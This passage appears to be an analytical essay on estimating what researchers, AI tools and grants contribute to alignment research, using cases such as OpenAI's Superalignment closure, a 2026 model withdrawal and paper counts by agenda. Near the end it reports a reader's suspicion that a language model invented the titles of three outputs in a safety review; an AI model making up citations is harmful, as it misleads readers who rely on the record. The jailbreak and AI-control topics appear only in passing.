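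None of the three papers studies alignment research. Such a study would compare affected alignment researchers in Italy with those in France or Spain, and there are too few of them. Even with 50 in each group, which is surely generous, it could detect only a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, while Bonabi and colleagues needed tens of thousands of people to find a change of 6.4 per cent. Four weeks is also too short to have a visible effect on papers that take a year.

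The ban is more useful for roughly estimating how much early chatbots helped people who write code. In the hypothetical field used earlier, where headcount doubles and output triples, allowing for a gain of 6.4 per cent per person lowers the elasticity of output with respect to headcount from 1.58 to about 1.5. If alignment researchers gained about as much as these programmers, ChatGPT accounts for very little of the growth in safety papers up to 2024. The estimate does not cover the coding agents of 2026.

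### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two far stronger tools, Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also covered foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

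The order as written would have made an excellent natural experiment, because two researchers in the same office, on the same project, would have had different tools depending on their nationality. But Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarizing a legal analysis by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of all its users, so it shut the models off worldwide. That left no country whose researchers could serve as a comparison group with continued access.

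The affected group is therefore everyone who was using the two models, and the best remaining comparison is with researchers who relied on other companies' models. Those researchers chose their tools, perhaps because they do a different kind of work. They also faced a disruption in the same weeks, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval, as Lee (2026) reported on 29 June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. If neither group had the model it wanted, comparing them would understate the value of the missing models.

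The shutdown offers a second possible comparison. The government allowed a restricted release of Mythos 5 on 26 June, so some organisations regained access a few days before the rest. But officials chose those organisations, presumably for their importance to national security, and a few days' head start is hardly long enough to have a measurable effect.

The cause of the order seems to have had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's alignment research. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. But the news could have led some safety researchers to drop their projects and study jailbreaks, or write about the government's decision. If so, their output in late June would reflect a change of subject as well as the loss of a tool.

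The shutdown was also short and came early. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how it interrupted a period of first experiments with the new models, so many people had not yet built their work around them and could go back to older ones. The shutdown lasted eighteen days, or about 5 per cent of a year. Even if every affected researcher had lost half of their output during that time, their total for the year would have fallen by only 2.5 per cent. No count of papers is precise enough to show a drop that small, though daily records of code and experiments might be.

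The most useful records may be inside companies. Anthropic couldn't verify its customers' nationality, but employers generally know that of their own staff. If an AI company kept one of these models available to its American researchers during those weeks and withheld it from their foreign colleagues, its logs would allow a comparison between the two groups that the worldwide shutdown made impossible elsewhere.

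## What does the dissolution of a research team reveal?

AI companies sometimes close an entire research team, which is a far bigger change than losing a model for eighteen days. If researchers drive progress, work on the team's agenda should slow down afterwards while comparable agendas continue as before. A difference-in-differences estimate sets one change against the other:

effect of the closure = change in output on the closed team's agenda − change in output on a comparable agenda

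The subtraction removes the effect of anything that helped both agendas equally, such as better coding assistants. But the team's members usually keep working somewhere, often on the same problem, and companies close teams for reasons that can themselves affect research output.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The best-documented case began in July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at scale with large amounts of compute. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over the four years.

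The team lasted ten months. In December 2023 it published experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, and in May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun merging the team's work into its other research weeks earlier, so the change had no single date.

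Field-wide totals can't show the effect of a closure this size. If headcount grew steadily between the 2022 and 2025 counts, the field had about 450 technical safety staff in May 2024 and was adding 25 people about every three months.

### How much compute did the team have?

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after a struggle for resources.

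One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is 100 units, the source's possible readings of the promise give very different amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Due by mid-May 2024 | Due over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 17 | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 4.3 | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then the rest | 0.9 | 20 |

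Under the last two readings, a team with far less than 20 units in May 2024 might still have received all the compute it was due by then. The refused requests are therefore better evidence of a shortage than the team's failure to receive the full 20 per cent. The pledge also covered only compute that OpenAI already had. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 5 units would fall from 5 per cent of the total to 0.6 per cent in three years.

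OpenAI later described the pledge differently. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, US senators asked whether the company would honour it and, if not, what share of its compute was going to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the pledge and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. NDTV reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, repeated this on social media in August 2024. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". But it also described work on the safety of existing products as additional to the new effort, so counting all safety work towards the 20 per cent is a loose reading of the pledge.

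An analyst who used the announced figure would think the team had published rather little despite having abundant compute. If the team was short of compute, its closure could also make researchers look less valuable than they are, because they contribute less when they can't run their experiments.

### Where did the people go?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained by August 2024. He had left in April and was a critic of the company, so his count is rough, but Goldman names ten of those who left. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

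Leike went to Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), as did Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another member of the team. Both had worked on the December 2023 paper. In a 2026 study, Wen, Leike, Kirchner and two colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, with the 2023 method as one of the baselines. They called the agents Automated Alignment Researchers, which is almost exactly what the Superalignment team had set out to build.

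So the closure partly moved the agenda from one company to another. The gap of more than two years between the two papers doesn't measure the delay the closure caused, because the later study needed AI agents that nobody had in 2024, and OpenAI might have had to wait for them too. The move was fairly easy because the method was public and the new experiments used small open-weight models. Research that depended on OpenAI's private code or largest models would have been harder to restart elsewhere.

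A hypothetical example shows how much these moves can distort an estimate. A team of 25 writes ten papers a year, or 0.4 per person. After the company closes the team, ten members join a competitor and continue the work at the same pace. Seven transfer to other teams and spend half their time on the old agenda, and eight stop working on it.

| Comparison | Apparent loss of papers a year |
|---|---|
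| The company before and after | 8.6 |
| Everyone working on the agenda, before and after | 4.6 |
| The company compared with the competitor | 12.6 |

The agenda lost 4.6 papers a year because it lost the equivalent of 11.5 full-time researchers, or 0.4 papers per researcher. An analyst who assumed it had lost all 25 would credit each with only 0.18 papers a year, less than half the true figure. Using the competitor as the comparison group is even worse. The ten people who moved there are counted both as their old company's loss and as the competitor's gain, so the estimated loss is more papers than the team ever wrote.

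### Why did the company close the team?

Suppose a team writes ten papers a year, but its main idea is running out and it would write only six next year. The company notices and closes the team, and other people then write three papers on the topic. Output has fallen by seven papers, but the closure caused only three of that drop, since the other four would have been lost anyway. An analyst who attributes the whole drop to the loss of staff therefore overestimates what the staff contributed.

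A closure that follows an internal conflict can produce the opposite error. Suppose the idea is still good, but managers refuse the team compute in its last year, and its output drops from ten papers to six. They then close the team, and output drops to three. Comparing the last year with the next one shows a loss of three papers, but the conflict as a whole reduced output by seven.

Superalignment looks much more like the second case. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). Lawfare found it implausible that the team had simply become unnecessary, because its leaders were giving up perhaps their best chance to work on the problem they thought most important. Their departure is good evidence of what Leike and Sutskever believed, but weaker evidence of what management believed. In Kahn's reading,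 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike with much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. They may have valued the agenda less without thinking that the team had done poor work.

Even the reasons people gave for leaving may be incomplete. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, which gave critics a financial reason to keep quiet. Altman said the company had never used the clause and would remove it.

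It's also hard to choose a normal period for comparison. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. One source said the shortage went back to the team's beginning. If that person is right, the team never had a normal period, and an analyst would have to use the members' output from before July 2023, when many of them belonged to OpenAI's earlier alignment team.

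Holmes suggests in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that reassigned researchers might also do better in their new teams, though he grants that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. Axios reports that Google and Meta had also dispersed safety teams, and that all the companies said this spread the work more widely. Critics replied that a dedicated team is better at securing resources. Counting papers by team name can't settle the disagreement, because the old team's count falls to zero whether its members do more safety research or less.

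### Other closures

OpenAI's later reorganisations are less useful as tests of what alignment researchers contribute. In October 2024 it closed AGI Readiness, a team that advised the company on how prepared the world was for more capable AI. According to Quartz, the team's economists moved under OpenAI's chief economist and its other members joined other teams. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the team's head, Miles Brundage, left to work on AI policy at a nonprofit, partly because of growing limits on what he could publish. The team mostly did policy work, so its closure provides little evidence about technical alignment.

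The Mission Alignment team had even less to do with alignment research, despite its name. OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven employees moved to other teams in early 2026 and its leader became the company's "chief futurist". A study that identified alignment research teams by name would wrongly include it.

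In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second such merger in under two years. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams each took one subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job. If the number of researchers stayed the same, the reorganization doesn't test how headcount affects alignment progress, whichever description is correct.

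In 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began to favour policy and communications over technical research because it judged that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It kept some alignment research going, "though much less than before", a member of its communications team said. An analyst shouldn't attribute the later decline in MIRI's technical output to the loss of staff alone, because MIRI expected little from that work even with the staff.

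MIRI's second reason for the change was that policy work looked more promising, because ChatGPT's release had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss extinction risk. The same release probably drew other people into safety research. A study comparing MIRI with the rest of the field after 2023 would therefore be comparing groups whose involvement in technical work AI progress had changed in opposite directions.

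### When eminent scientists die

Studying sudden deaths avoids some of these problems. A scientist who dies suddenly can't join a competitor, and her death has nothing to do with how well her research was going. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues have used such deaths in two studies of the life sciences.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compares the collaborators of 112 eminent scientists who died early and unexpectedly with the collaborators of similar scientists who were still alive. After a death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close their research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

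If one leader's departure had the same effect on a team of 25, the team would lose the work of one or two people in addition to the leader's own. Superalignment may have lost more. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments over compute, and most university researchers don't depend on a colleague to get compute.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examines what happened to the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, their collaborators published much less in those fields, but other scientists published about 8 per cent more. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from people new to the field. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leading figures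 while they were alive.

This can hide a large loss in the totals. In a hypothetical field with 100 papers a year, a scientist's collaborators write 20 and outsiders write 80. If outsiders write 8 per cent more after the scientist dies, they add 6.4 papers, which offsets a fall of about a third in the collaborators' output. An analyst who looked only at the total would see almost no change and conclude that the scientist had made no difference.

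A team closure probably doesn't open up a field in the same way. Leike and Kirchner stayed active in weak-to-strong supervision, so outsiders who had deferred to them had no new reason to stop. The topic was also new, with little of the established hierarchy that can keep people out of older fields. If outsiders did take it up in 2024, the closure would be only one possible explanation. Five months before closing the team, OpenAI had published the method and offered $10 million in alignment grants.

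### What would a better study track?

A better study would start with everyone on the team before the trouble began. For Superalignment, that means using a list from autumn 2023 rather than the 25 people who remained in May 2024, because the researchers with the best offers may have left first. The analyst would follow each person for several years and record how much time they spent on the old agenda, whoever employed them. The analyst could then compare them with researchers of similar experience at companies that neither closed a safety team nor hired from Superalignment.

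She would also need to know when each paper began. The team's weak-to-strong paper appeared at ICML in July 2024, two months after OpenAI closed the team, so a count by publication date would classify it as work from after the closure. She would also have to account for projects that never became papers. According to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of compute had already blocked some of the team's more ambitious ideas. Only former members could say which of these they later restarted or dropped, and how long it took to rebuild code they had left behind.

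A study should record each person's compute before and after each move. If a researcher moves from a team that can't get processors to one that can, her output may rise even though losing her old team harmed her work. A study without this information would conclude that breaking up teams makes researchers more productive.

Publication rules can create the same illusion. Suppose a researcher finishes four projects a year at both companies, but the first lets her publish two and the second all four. Her paper count doubles when she moves, even though she is doing the same amount of research. This may well matter for OpenAI, where Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of AGI. The analyst could ask former members how many finished projects each employer kept private, though confidentiality agreements might stop them from answering.

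Even with perfect records, comparing 25 people with 25 matched others would reliably detect only differences in output of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Pooling several closures would help, but few of the other closures involved technical alignment teams. The result would also apply more directly to closing teams than to hiring, because a closure breaks up experienced people who share code and plans, while a newly funded researcher usually still has to learn them.

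## Can comparing research agendas remove the causes they share?

A research agenda usually has more people and papers than one team, so comparing agendas should give steadier numbers than studying a team's closure. It might also avoid the problem of missing data on tools. Publicity about ChatGPT, cheaper compute and the growth of the big conferences affected every agenda at about the same time. An analyst could therefore use difference-in-differences again to compare an agenda that received a large grant with one that did not.

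In an invented example, the funded agenda goes from 40 papers a year to 120, while an unfunded one goes from 30 to 60.

| Agenda | Before | After | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 40 | 120 | +80 | 3-fold |
| Unfunded | 30 | 60 | +30 | 2-fold |

An analyst who subtracts the changes credits the grant with 80 − 30 = 50 papers a year. An analyst who compares growth rates assumes that without the grant the funded agenda would have doubled like the unfunded one, reaching 80 papers a year. She therefore credits the grant with 40 and concludes that it multiplied output by 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5.

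Each calculation relies on a guess, which nobody can check directly, about what would have happened without the grant. Subtraction assumes that the funded agenda would have added 30 papers, as the unfunded one did. The growth-rate version assumes that it would have doubled. Economists call this kind of assumption parallel trends. The two versions can't both be right, because the agendas started at different sizes. Growth rates usually suit paper counts better, since a tool that saves everyone a day a week adds more papers to a big agenda than to a small one.

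Chance could also explain the difference in growth. If paper counts vary from year to year as much as independent random events would, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the factor of 1.5 runs from about 0.85 to 2.6. That range includes 1, so one agenda tripling while another doubles does not establish that the grant had any effect.

### When one agenda gains more from the same models

Suppose that better open-weight models alone would have multiplied the funded agenda's output by 2.5, because its researchers study the internals of such models. Without the grant, they would have published 100 papers, so the grant added only 20 and its factor falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The comparison removed the doubling shared by both agendas but left the rest of the models' effect in the grant's estimate.

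Let T stand for tool quality, as before, and give each agenda its own elasticity γ. In logarithms, the comparison then yields

estimated effect = true effect + (γ of funded agenda − γ of unfunded agenda) × rise in ln T

In the example, this is ln 1.5 = ln 1.2 + ln 1.25. If the two γs are equal, the analyst doesn't need to know how much tools improved, which is the method's main advantage. If they differ, the error grows as tools improve, so waiting for more years of data can increase the error.

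The error can also make a grant look harmful. Suppose a funder backs a mathematical agenda whose output would otherwise have grown by 10 per cent. The grant multiplies that output by 1.5, so it grows by 65 per cent instead. If an unfunded interpretability agenda doubled its output over the same period, comparing the two would suggest that the grant cut output by 17.5 per cent.

Nobody seems to have measured γ for any alignment agenda, but the kind of work involved suggests roughly who gains from what:

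| Tool | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Essential for most work | Needed for many training experiments, optional for debates between models | Hardly any use |
| Software for looking inside models | Large gain | Small gain in most work | Hardly any use |
| Coding agents | Large gain on short experiments | Large gain where progress has a clear score | Little gain from coding, perhaps more from help with proofs |

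Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents and goals are. Arb Research lists ten outputs for it in 2025, including an essay called *What Is The Alignment Problem?* and a paper on games between computable players. A better version of Llama would have helped little with either. By contrast, one of the 44 outputs listed for sparse coding, the agenda that includes sparse autoencoders, extends a method to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

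Scalable oversight is harder to place because researchers within it work so differently. Arb Research lists six outputs on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth. One is a theoretical protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and another uses debates between locally run language models. These two kinds of work must have very different γs, so the agenda's average γ will change whenever the mix of work changes.

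The agenda that gains most may also change over time. Open weights and TransformerLens favoured interpretability in 2023. By April 2026, Anthropic's agents had beaten human researchers on weak-to-strong supervision, a scalable oversight problem, and models' progress in research mathematics may now be helping theorists too. An analyst who used the difference between γs measured in 2023 to correct a 2026 comparison might adjust it in the wrong direction.

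### What data exist for each agenda?

The three-conference count of safety papers comes closest to what a study needs. It places each paper in one of 17 subfields, and the underlying files are public, so anyone can count the papers in each subfield by year. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

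Seventeen subfields over eight years give 136 yearly counts, but six of the subfields contain 2,061 of the 2,328 papers. The other eleven average three papers a year each. Agent foundations has 27 papers across the eight years, so a rise from three to six in one year could easily be chance. Work on scheming, monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities began from almost nothing, and a growth rate can't be calculated from zero.

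Most of the work on some agendas also doesn't appear at the conferences. Arb Research found 22 outputs on AI control for the 2025 review, compared with nine conference papers in eight years.

Arb Research's yearly review covers blog posts as well as papers, and adds rough staff numbers. The most recent edition, the third, runs to 30 November 2025. Its estimates can be set beside those in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024):

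| Agenda | Staff, 2024 edition | Staff, 2025 edition | Outputs listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 10–50 | 50–100 | 44 |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 10–50 | 2–20 | 4 |
| Causal abstraction | 1–10 | 10–30 | 3 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 | 6 |

(Causal abstraction tries to match the parts of a network to the steps of an algorithm that people can follow. The learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both humans and AI.)

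These ranges are too wide to give useful growth rates. The staff working on sparse coding may have stayed at 50 or grown tenfold, from 10 to 100. The staff working on weak-to-strong supervision may have doubled, from 10 to 20, or fallen from 50 to two. Dividing the growth factor for sparse coding by the one for weak-to-strong supervision could give anything from 0.5 to 250. Some of the apparent fall in weak-to-strong supervision may be a late effect of OpenAI closing its Superalignment team, but the numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

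Some changes in the estimates are probably new guesses. The compilers estimated that "iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting models after their initial training, involved over 1,000 people in 2024 and over 500 in 2025. It seems unlikely that mass layoffs caused the drop.

Causal abstraction shows how this could mislead a funder. The 2024 edition reports $737,000 in publicly announced funding for it in 2023–24, compared with $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda. A year later, the estimate for causal abstraction had risen from 1–10 people to 10–30, while the learning-theoretic agenda still had three. At least some of this growth came from a fuller list of researchers, though a funder could credit it all to the larger grants. The 2024 entry names only Atticus Geiger, while the 2025 entry names seven researchers, including Christopher Potts, who had published on causal abstraction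 with Geiger in 2021.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes its latest taxonomy as specific to 2025 and does not present its editions as a series. Agendas were split and merged while the taxonomy was being written. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because more effort went into the search. Growth in the field alone, which the review estimates at around 20 per cent a year, would have raised the 2024 count only to 360 in 2025.

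They also stopped collecting public funding figures in 2025, so a study would need another source for who received money. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants from public sources, is one place to start. But funders mostly make grants to organisations and people, so the money would still have to be divided among agendas. Conference papers also name funders in their acknowledgements, but using these would be circular, because they omit grants that led to no paper.

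Errors in individual entries matter when an agenda has few outputs. A reader whose work appears in the 2025 review reported that the entry listing it gave invented titles for all three outputs, though the links were correct. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the titles.

Fellowship projects offer an earlier view of where researchers are heading. In December 2026, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg) collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled them by theme. Garg compares a fellowship project to a bet, which makes it useful evidence of what mentors thought promising before the results came in, but it measures input. Tracking changes would require labelling earlier rounds in the same way.

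A panel study, which follows the same agendas over several years, is therefore possible now only for conference papers in the six large subfields. To include smaller agendas, someone would have to apply one fixed set of definitions to every edition of the review. The compilers have published their code and about 3,300 candidate links for 2025, which would help with counting papers. Reconstructing how many people worked on each agenda in 2023 would be much harder.

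### Agendas share people and ideas

Agendas would still overlap even with better counts. The 2025 review has separate entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", but both list the same ten people and the same estimate of 30 to 60 staff. A paper on scaling laws for scalable oversight appears under two agendas. SPAR (2026), a mentorship programme, advertised a project on detecting misaligned agents from their internal activity and tagged it as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. The stream in MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* covers scalable oversight, control, interpretability, robustness and security. A grant for one of these projects could easily raise output in both agendas being compared.

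Researchers also change agendas. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* describes a fellow who moved into developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a model during training. The retrospective counts the move as an important effect of the fellowship because it might not have happened otherwise.

When researchers move from an unfunded agenda to a funded one, a comparison of the two counts the move twice. The same happens when a team closes and its members join the competitor used for comparison. If a grant attracts ten researchers from the unfunded agenda who each write one paper a year, the funded agenda gains ten papers a year and the unfunded one loses ten. The difference-in-differences estimate of the grant's effect is then 20 papers a year, though the two agendas together publish no more than before.

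Shared ideas have the opposite effect. Suppose the grant adds 20 papers to the funded agenda and also produces a method that leads to 10 more in the unfunded one. The estimated effect is then 10 papers, although the grant produced 30. Such spillovers are plausible, since researchers have used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, to make models forget particular knowledge and to describe what people prefer in chatbot replies. Both topics matter to people outside interpretability.

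Career records could help track researchers' moves between agendas. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* introduces a dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni but leaves open what share of them stay in the field. The records would also need to show what each person worked on, because someone can change agendas without changing jobs.

An analyst could avoid most spillovers by comparing agendas that have little to do with each other. Few people or ideas move between research on sparse autoencoders and the theory of rational agents, for example. But distant agendas tend to use different tools, so their γs differ most. Close agendas have similar γs but share people and ideas, so it's hard to find a pair that avoids both problems.

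### Why did this agenda get the money?

Coefficient Giving increased its technical safety grants after concluding that better models had made experimental work more tractable. A funder who reasons this way will favour agendas with a high γ. The difference between the γs in the formula is then positive, so the comparison overstates what the money achieved.

An analyst may also have no unfunded agenda to use as a comparison. Both the 2024 and 2025 reviews list the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly". She could compare agendas that received more money with agendas that received less, but one funder may start supporting an agenda as another stops. She would therefore need each agenda's total funding for each year, which the public records don't provide.

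The timing is also uncertain. *A genealogy of AI safety* assembles 323 events across 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026 and reports that money and research attention tend to arrive years apart. A grant may therefore arrive after an agenda has already taken off, or so early that a study ending two years later misses most of its effect.

### A paper is not a fixed amount of research

Even within AI, papers differ a lot between subfields. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Computer vision had the most academic influence, while work on the web and information retrieval had the strongest ties to industry. They also cite earlier research on computer science, which found that the number of authors grew quickly in emerging areas such as bioinformatics and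 more slowly in theory. These findings aren't about alignment, but similar differences seem likely there.

Comparing growth rates in paper counts corrects for constant differences in the work each paper takes. If a theory paper always takes three times as much work as an experimental paper, the factor of three cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the work per paper changes more in one agenda than in the other. Coding agents might lead experimenters to publish two small papers where they would once have published one large one, while theorists carry on as before. The experimenters' paper count would then double without any more research being done.

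Broader counts can be even less uniform. One of the six outputs listed for the learning-theoretic agenda in 2025 is an entire category of forum posts, which counts the same as one short paper.

### Repairing the comparison

An analyst could address the unequal γs most directly by using papers from before a tool's release to measure how much each agenda needed what the tool provides. For open weights, the analyst could sample papers from 2022, before Meta released Llama, and record the share in each agenda that needed access to a model's weights. Papers from after the release would give a less reliable measure, because researchers choose projects that new tools have made easy, and a grant may affect that choice.

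In the invented example, suppose 60 per cent of the funded agenda's early papers needed weights, compared with 20 per cent of the unfunded agenda's. The analyst then finds another unfunded agenda that also had 60 per cent and grew 2.5-fold. Dividing the funded agenda's threefold growth by 2.5 gives the correct factor of 1.2.

Early papers are a poor guide if a tool creates a kind of research that nobody could do before. For coding agents, an analyst would want to know what share of their time researchers in each agenda spent programming in, say, 2024, but papers don't record this. She would also need a separate measure for each tool. With three tools, she would have to estimate five unknowns (the grant effect, three tool effects and a common trend) from only six large subfields.

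Checking whether the funded agenda was already growing faster before the grant is easier. But similar growth in those years is reassuring only if tools changed then in ways similar to how they changed later. Two agendas might have grown at the same rate until 2024 and then diverged once coding agents became useful, with or without a grant. With counts this small, the check could also miss a large difference in earlier growth.

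Another approach is a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unfunded agendas that resembles the funded one before the grant. Economists developed the method to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, which they compared with a mix of other Spanish regions. In the table below, an equal mix of two unfunded agendas matches the funded agenda exactly in the three years before the grant:

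| Agenda | Three years before | Two years before | Last year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfunded, low reliance on open models | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Unfunded, high reliance on open models | 30 | 40 | 50 | 140 |
| Equal mix of the two | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Funded | 20 | 30 | 40 | 120 |

The mix reaches 100 papers after the grant, so the analyst credits the grant with 20, which is correct in this example. She got this answer without measuring reliance on open models because the mix happened to rely on them as much as the funded agenda did. A match over the earlier years makes equal reliance more likely if open models were already affecting output then, but three years of numbers could also match by accident. For coding agents, there are hardly any earlier years to match.

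Interpretability has been the largest subfield since 2023, so no weighted average of the others can reach its paper count. An analyst could match growth rates instead, but subfields that grew as fast from a tiny base may differ from interpretability in other ways.

She would also have trouble telling a real effect from luck. The usual test is to pretend that each unfunded agenda received the grant, repeat the calculation, and see how often the gap is as large as the real one. With six subfields, the funded one would have the largest gap by chance one time in six. Even with all 17, that would happen 5.9 per cent of the time, just above the standard 5 per cent threshold.

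None of these methods makes paper counts a better measure of progress. An analyst who wants a better measure could ask experts to rate results from both agendas, produced before and after the grant, without telling them who had funding. The experts would read a short description of what each result established, with names and acknowledgements removed. The analyst could then compare the change in ratings the same way as the change in paper counts, provided that a given rating means the same thing in both agendas.

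Experts are also likely to value their own agenda more highly, so each result should go to some judges from outside its agenda. But those judges may struggle to tell how much a theorem or a new kind of autoencoder matters.

In a field this size, many judges will recognise the work even without names on it, and they may know who funded it. Dates are even harder to hide, because an experiment on a 2025 model can't have taken place in 2022. The analyst could at least ask the judges to guess which results had funding, and check whether their guesses are better than chance.
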